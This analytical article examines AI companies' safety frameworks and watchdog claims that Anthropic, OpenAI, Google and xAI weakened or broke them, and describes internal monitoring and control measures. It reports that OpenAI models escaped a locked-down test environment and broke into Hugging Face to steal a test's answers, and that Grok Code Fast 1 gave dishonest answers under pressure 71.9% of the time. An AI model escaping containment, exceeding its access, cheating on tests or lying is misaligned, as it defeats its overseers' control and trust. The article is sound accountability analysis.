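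The main objection to Kaplan's argument is that every company can use it. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, warned in its *AI Safety Newsletter #69* of a "vicious cycle" in which looser commitments speed up AI development and the extra speed becomes a reason to loosen them further. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". They argued that the investors and computing providers behind billion-dollar training runs would not accept limits that reduced their returns.

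The Midas Project's explanation of why the policy failed is close to Kaplan's. Gallagher says it failed because it applied to Anthropic alone. Anthropic responded to this problem by dropping the pledge, but Gallagher wants minimum standards that bind every company.

Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* suggested another motive, linking the change to a dispute with the Pentagon, which had given Anthropic until that Friday to allow the military unrestricted use of its model. The timing is weak evidence of a connection, because the dispute was about how the military could use the model, which a pledge to pause training does not affect. Anthropic was also refusing to allow the model to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that fire without human involvement.

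Unlike the deletion of March 2025, this edit ended a promise, because Anthropic had made that promise in the Responsible Scaling Policy itself. Anthropic announced and explained the change, as the Seoul text requires. But in paragraph IV of the same text, Anthropic and the other signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below their thresholds. In July 2026 Anthropic still listed the Seoul commitments alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and it has not publicly reconciled the two.

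### Whether the pattern holds beyond Anthropic

Both policy changes that Gallagher cites from Watchtower are Anthropic's, which could reflect the Midas Project's choice of examples more than the state of the industry. The Future of Life Institute's side-by-side assessment of the leading companies is a partial check on this. In July 2026 it found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, as well as Anthropic, had weakened or voided their pledges to pause. The institute is not neutral on this subject, since it organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. But the changes are in published documents that anyone can compare.

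The institute also found revisions that strengthened a framework. It credited Google DeepMind with adding the risks of manipulation and misalignment to its framework. Google DeepMind added manipulation in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own framework.

It recommended that OpenAI set thresholds that outsiders can measure and enforce, and promise to notify the authorities when a model crosses one. It also told the company to end its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews OpenAI's risk findings. The leaders have had the final decision since the first version of the framework in 2023, so a log of changes would not have included this power.

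## Watchtower's claims that companies broke their own policies

In Watchtower's other entries, The Midas Project accuses companies of breaking policies that were in force at the time. For three of these, the public record is detailed enough to compare what the company promised with what it did. The Midas Project's case against xAI is the strongest, and its case against Google is the weakest.

### OpenAI and the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

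OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as "High" for cybersecurity, which roughly means able to automate attacks on reasonably well-defended systems. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable. But the model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's cyber tests, so the company could not rule it out and applied the High rating as a precaution.

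OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets several requirements for models rated High for cybersecurity. The dispute is over the requirement for safeguards against misalignment, in which a model deceives its developers or works against their intentions. This requirement applies to "large-scale internal deployment", so any breach was in how OpenAI's own staff used the model, not in the public release that drew attention.

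The two sides largely agree about what OpenAI did. The company monitored its staff's use of the model, but not in real time. It conceded in the system card that this monitoring could not prevent harm well enough to satisfy a Safeguards Report, the document in which OpenAI has to justify its protections. It argued that it did not need to meet that standard, which applied only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI called the wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it in future versions.

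Three passages of the framework bear on this reading:

- In the table of requirements, the words "in conjunction with" appear only in the column describing risks. There OpenAI explains that a model with both abilities could escape its controls. The column listing safeguards contains no such condition.
- In a table of topics for further research, OpenAI promises a misalignment safeguards report for models with High capabilities. The promise appears in the row on long-range autonomy.
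- In a list of arguments that could show a misaligned model to be safe, OpenAI includes the argument that the model cannot carry out tasks autonomously.

The plain wording favours the Midas Project, though OpenAI's drafters may have intended the narrower rule. The list of arguments OpenAI can make in a safeguards report includes a lack of autonomy, so it would be strange if a lack of autonomy also meant that no report was needed. OpenAI can fairly say that a safeguard exists to address the risk printed beside it, and that this risk depends on autonomy. The row in the research table also fits OpenAI's reading.

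Even under the narrower rule, OpenAI had to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It admitted it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that, according to a spokesperson, these tests and the company's own experts had found no such autonomy.

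The evidence in the system card is mixed. The model succeeded in 80% of OpenAI's simulated network attacks, up from 53% for its predecessor. US government testers found that it kept making progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours. But it solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, a test of multi-stage attacks run by the security company Irregular. Apollo Research, which tested the model for deception and sabotage, warned that its results might weaken safety arguments based mainly on what a model cannot do.

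OpenAI also handled uncertainty inconsistently. It assumed that the model had dangerous cyber skills because it could not rule them out, but it assumed that the model lacked autonomy even though it could not measure autonomy properly.

The Midas Project similarly noted that a less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It said OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Steven Adler and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed, according to Gallagher.

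The Midas Project also alleged a violation of SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. OpenAI told Nolan it was confident it had complied. The California Attorney General's office said it could not comment on investigations, even to confirm or deny one. No enforcement action appears to have become public since.

### What OpenAI has changed since the dispute

OpenAI has since adopted much stricter safeguards, but it does not appear to have rewritten the disputed passage. It has also changed which document California can enforce.

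On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach, but the *Frontier Governance Framework* states that it is the company's framework under California's SB 53. The new document repeats the High threshold for cyber capability almost word for word, as "Tier 2". It describes its tiers and gives examples but does not list required safeguards, and OpenAI promises only "appropriate" measures to keep risks acceptable. It also calls most of its tiers for loss of control "exploratory". A complaint like the one from February would now be harder to bring under SB 53. Anthropic's separate compliance document had much the same effect.

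In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a locked-down test environment and then broken into Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. The models were the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. Johnston returned to the February dispute, saying that the model responsible "clearly has long-range autonomy, so where are the safeguards now" (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*).

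The break-in does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy five months earlier. But the later models reportedly worked on their own for days, so they seem to have met even OpenAI's narrower condition for the safeguards. Johnston also thought that, on a plain reading, the models had reached "Critical", the level at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. He acknowledged some doubt, because one test for Critical requires exploits "of all severity levels" and it was unclear whether the models' exploits qualified. OpenAI did not directly answer Nolan's questions about the rating, but promised a technical report.

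In August OpenAI paused one form of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. By then it had preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had not covered every run in which models used tools. Under the new system, staff are expected to pause an activity if they cannot dismiss a top-priority alert within 30 minutes. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. For Astra, OpenAI introduced a mandatory alignment test before wider internal use, which is close to what its critics had said the framework already required.

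In the same August post, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026) described this as a rewrite in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. When OpenAI rated Astra Critical in *Path to Astra* on 1 September, it still linked to its April 2025 announcement of the framework. Four weeks later, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, covers alignment tests and close monitoring for models in internal use. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of the Preparedness Framework since the August post.

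### Google's update to Gemini 3 Deep Think

On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 reasons for longer before answering. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised in its safety framework to run evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any evaluations for this update.

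A Google spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Google DeepMind had reported on that model three months earlier in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). When the Midas Project followed up, the spokesperson added that Google had carried out "additional safety evaluations" confirming that the model was safe to launch.

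A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on 3.1 Pro. If so, users had access to an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google pointed to tests of the previous model.

The jump in score looks large enough for Google's promise to apply. Some of it may have come from longer reasoning, since Gallagher compares Deep Think with the standard model rather than the previous Deep Think. But the promise covers any material increase in performance, however Google achieved it.

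A breach is harder to establish. Google promised, in the words Gallagher quotes, to evaluate the model, and said in its second reply that it had. If so, Google kept this promise, and the remaining complaint is that outsiders could not see the results. The inference about Gemini 3.1 Pro matters more because, if it is correct, Google's first reply was wrong. The timing and the size of the gain make the inference plausible, but both are circumstantial evidence.

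Google DeepMind revised its framework on 17 April 2026, the first time it had done so without a press release. According to an outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the new version is an improvement but still depends on the company's internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

### xAI's limit on dishonest answers

In its August 2025 framework, xAI set an unusually clear condition for deploying a model: a "dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". MASK is a benchmark that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a dishonesty rate of 71.9% on MASK.

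xAI's justification, according to Gallagher, was that it had designed the model for coding, so the limit did not apply. But xAI had applied the limit to "system deployment" and made no exception for coding models. Gallagher adds that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with models that act on a user's behalf, as coding agents do.

xAI had a better defence in its own framework. For some types of release, it had written, the expected benefits "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark". Its example was giving trusted users a model that would help defenders against cyberattacks more than attackers. In the reply that Gallagher reports, though, xAI did not claim to have weighed the benefits of Grok Code Fast 1 against its dishonesty. This is the clearest breach of the three, even though the company had left itself a way out.

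Gallagher also writes that a later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, had an "honesty rate" of 49%, "just below the threshold". Gallagher almost certainly meant "dishonesty rate", because the threshold is a maximum for dishonest answers. If so, Grok 4.1 was about one percentage point under the limit, and this was not a second breach.

The limit lasted less than a year. xAI (2025) kept it word for word in a new framework dated 30 December, which the company said complied with SB 53. From January, a breach could therefore have led to legal penalties. In the version that took effect on 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) removed MASK, the numerical limit, and a rule that models must answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry.

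xAI replaced these numbers with a promise to proceed only if it determines that a model's risks are "acceptable". It refers to "risk tiers" but does not set them out. The new framework does go further than the old one by promising a full risk assessment at least once a year and naming harmful manipulation as one of four main areas of risk.

There are sensible reasons to stop relying on MASK. A model can lie in ways that one benchmark does not capture, and xAI had warned that a model might behave differently if it recognised a test. These are reasons to find a better measure, but xAI did not name one. It also did not explain the deletion in the new framework, although SB 53 requires a published justification for material changes.

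### Who should write the rules

Gallagher concludes that the law also needs minimum standards for safety frameworks, independent verification that companies follow them, and a barrier to weakening promises that become inconvenient. Gallagher thinks SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million would do little to deter a company like OpenAI, which is valued at $730 billion.

Each addition would have helped in at least one of these cases. A verifier with access to Google's records could have found out which model Deep Think used and what tests Google had run. An independent body could have ruled on OpenAI's wording before staff used GPT-5.3-Codex widely. A barrier to weakening promises might have stopped xAI from deleting its limit, or at least made it defend the decision. Verification would achieve little without minimum standards, because an auditor of xAI's newest framework would mostly check whether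 xAI had found its own risks acceptable.

Gallagher's model is financial accounting. In the United States, a specialist nonprofit writes the accounting standards and a federal regulator oversees it, so companies do not write the rules for their own audits. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a similar system for AI, in which the government would set the outcomes and license competing private bodies to work out how to achieve them.

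Gallagher summarises a different view from the policy writer Dean Ball, who thinks SB 53's lack of prescriptive rules is arguably a strength because the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. Ball wants technologists to lead instead.

The cases give Ball some support. If California had written xAI's limit into law in 2025, it would have made a single benchmark the test of honesty and allowed models to lie almost half the time. Legislators could not have written a precise rule on long-range autonomy, since OpenAI itself had no robust way to measure it.

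Gallagher accepts that policymakers probably should not write the technical standards. But Ball's argument does not show that each company should write and amend its own. An independent body of technologists would have the expertise Ball wants, though it might still move too slowly. The barrier to weakening promises, like legal penalties, would give companies a reason to promise less. A waiting period with outside review would reduce that incentive while still giving critics time to object.

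OpenAI has since moved some way towards outside verification. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research and two other groups would begin assessing its alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. In August, OpenAI had also asked California to require stronger cybersecurity and the monitoring of models during training, although it had lobbied against SB 53 the year before. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, the head of an AI control company, who warned that the cost of such rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors but added that the rules might still be necessary.

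Anthropic and OpenAI also disagree about how much power an outside evaluator should have. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* compares their proposals from June 2026. Anthropic's would let the government block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests. OpenAI's would not let the evaluator block a deployment, so an evaluator who agreed with the Midas Project about GPT-5.3-Codex could not have stopped its release.
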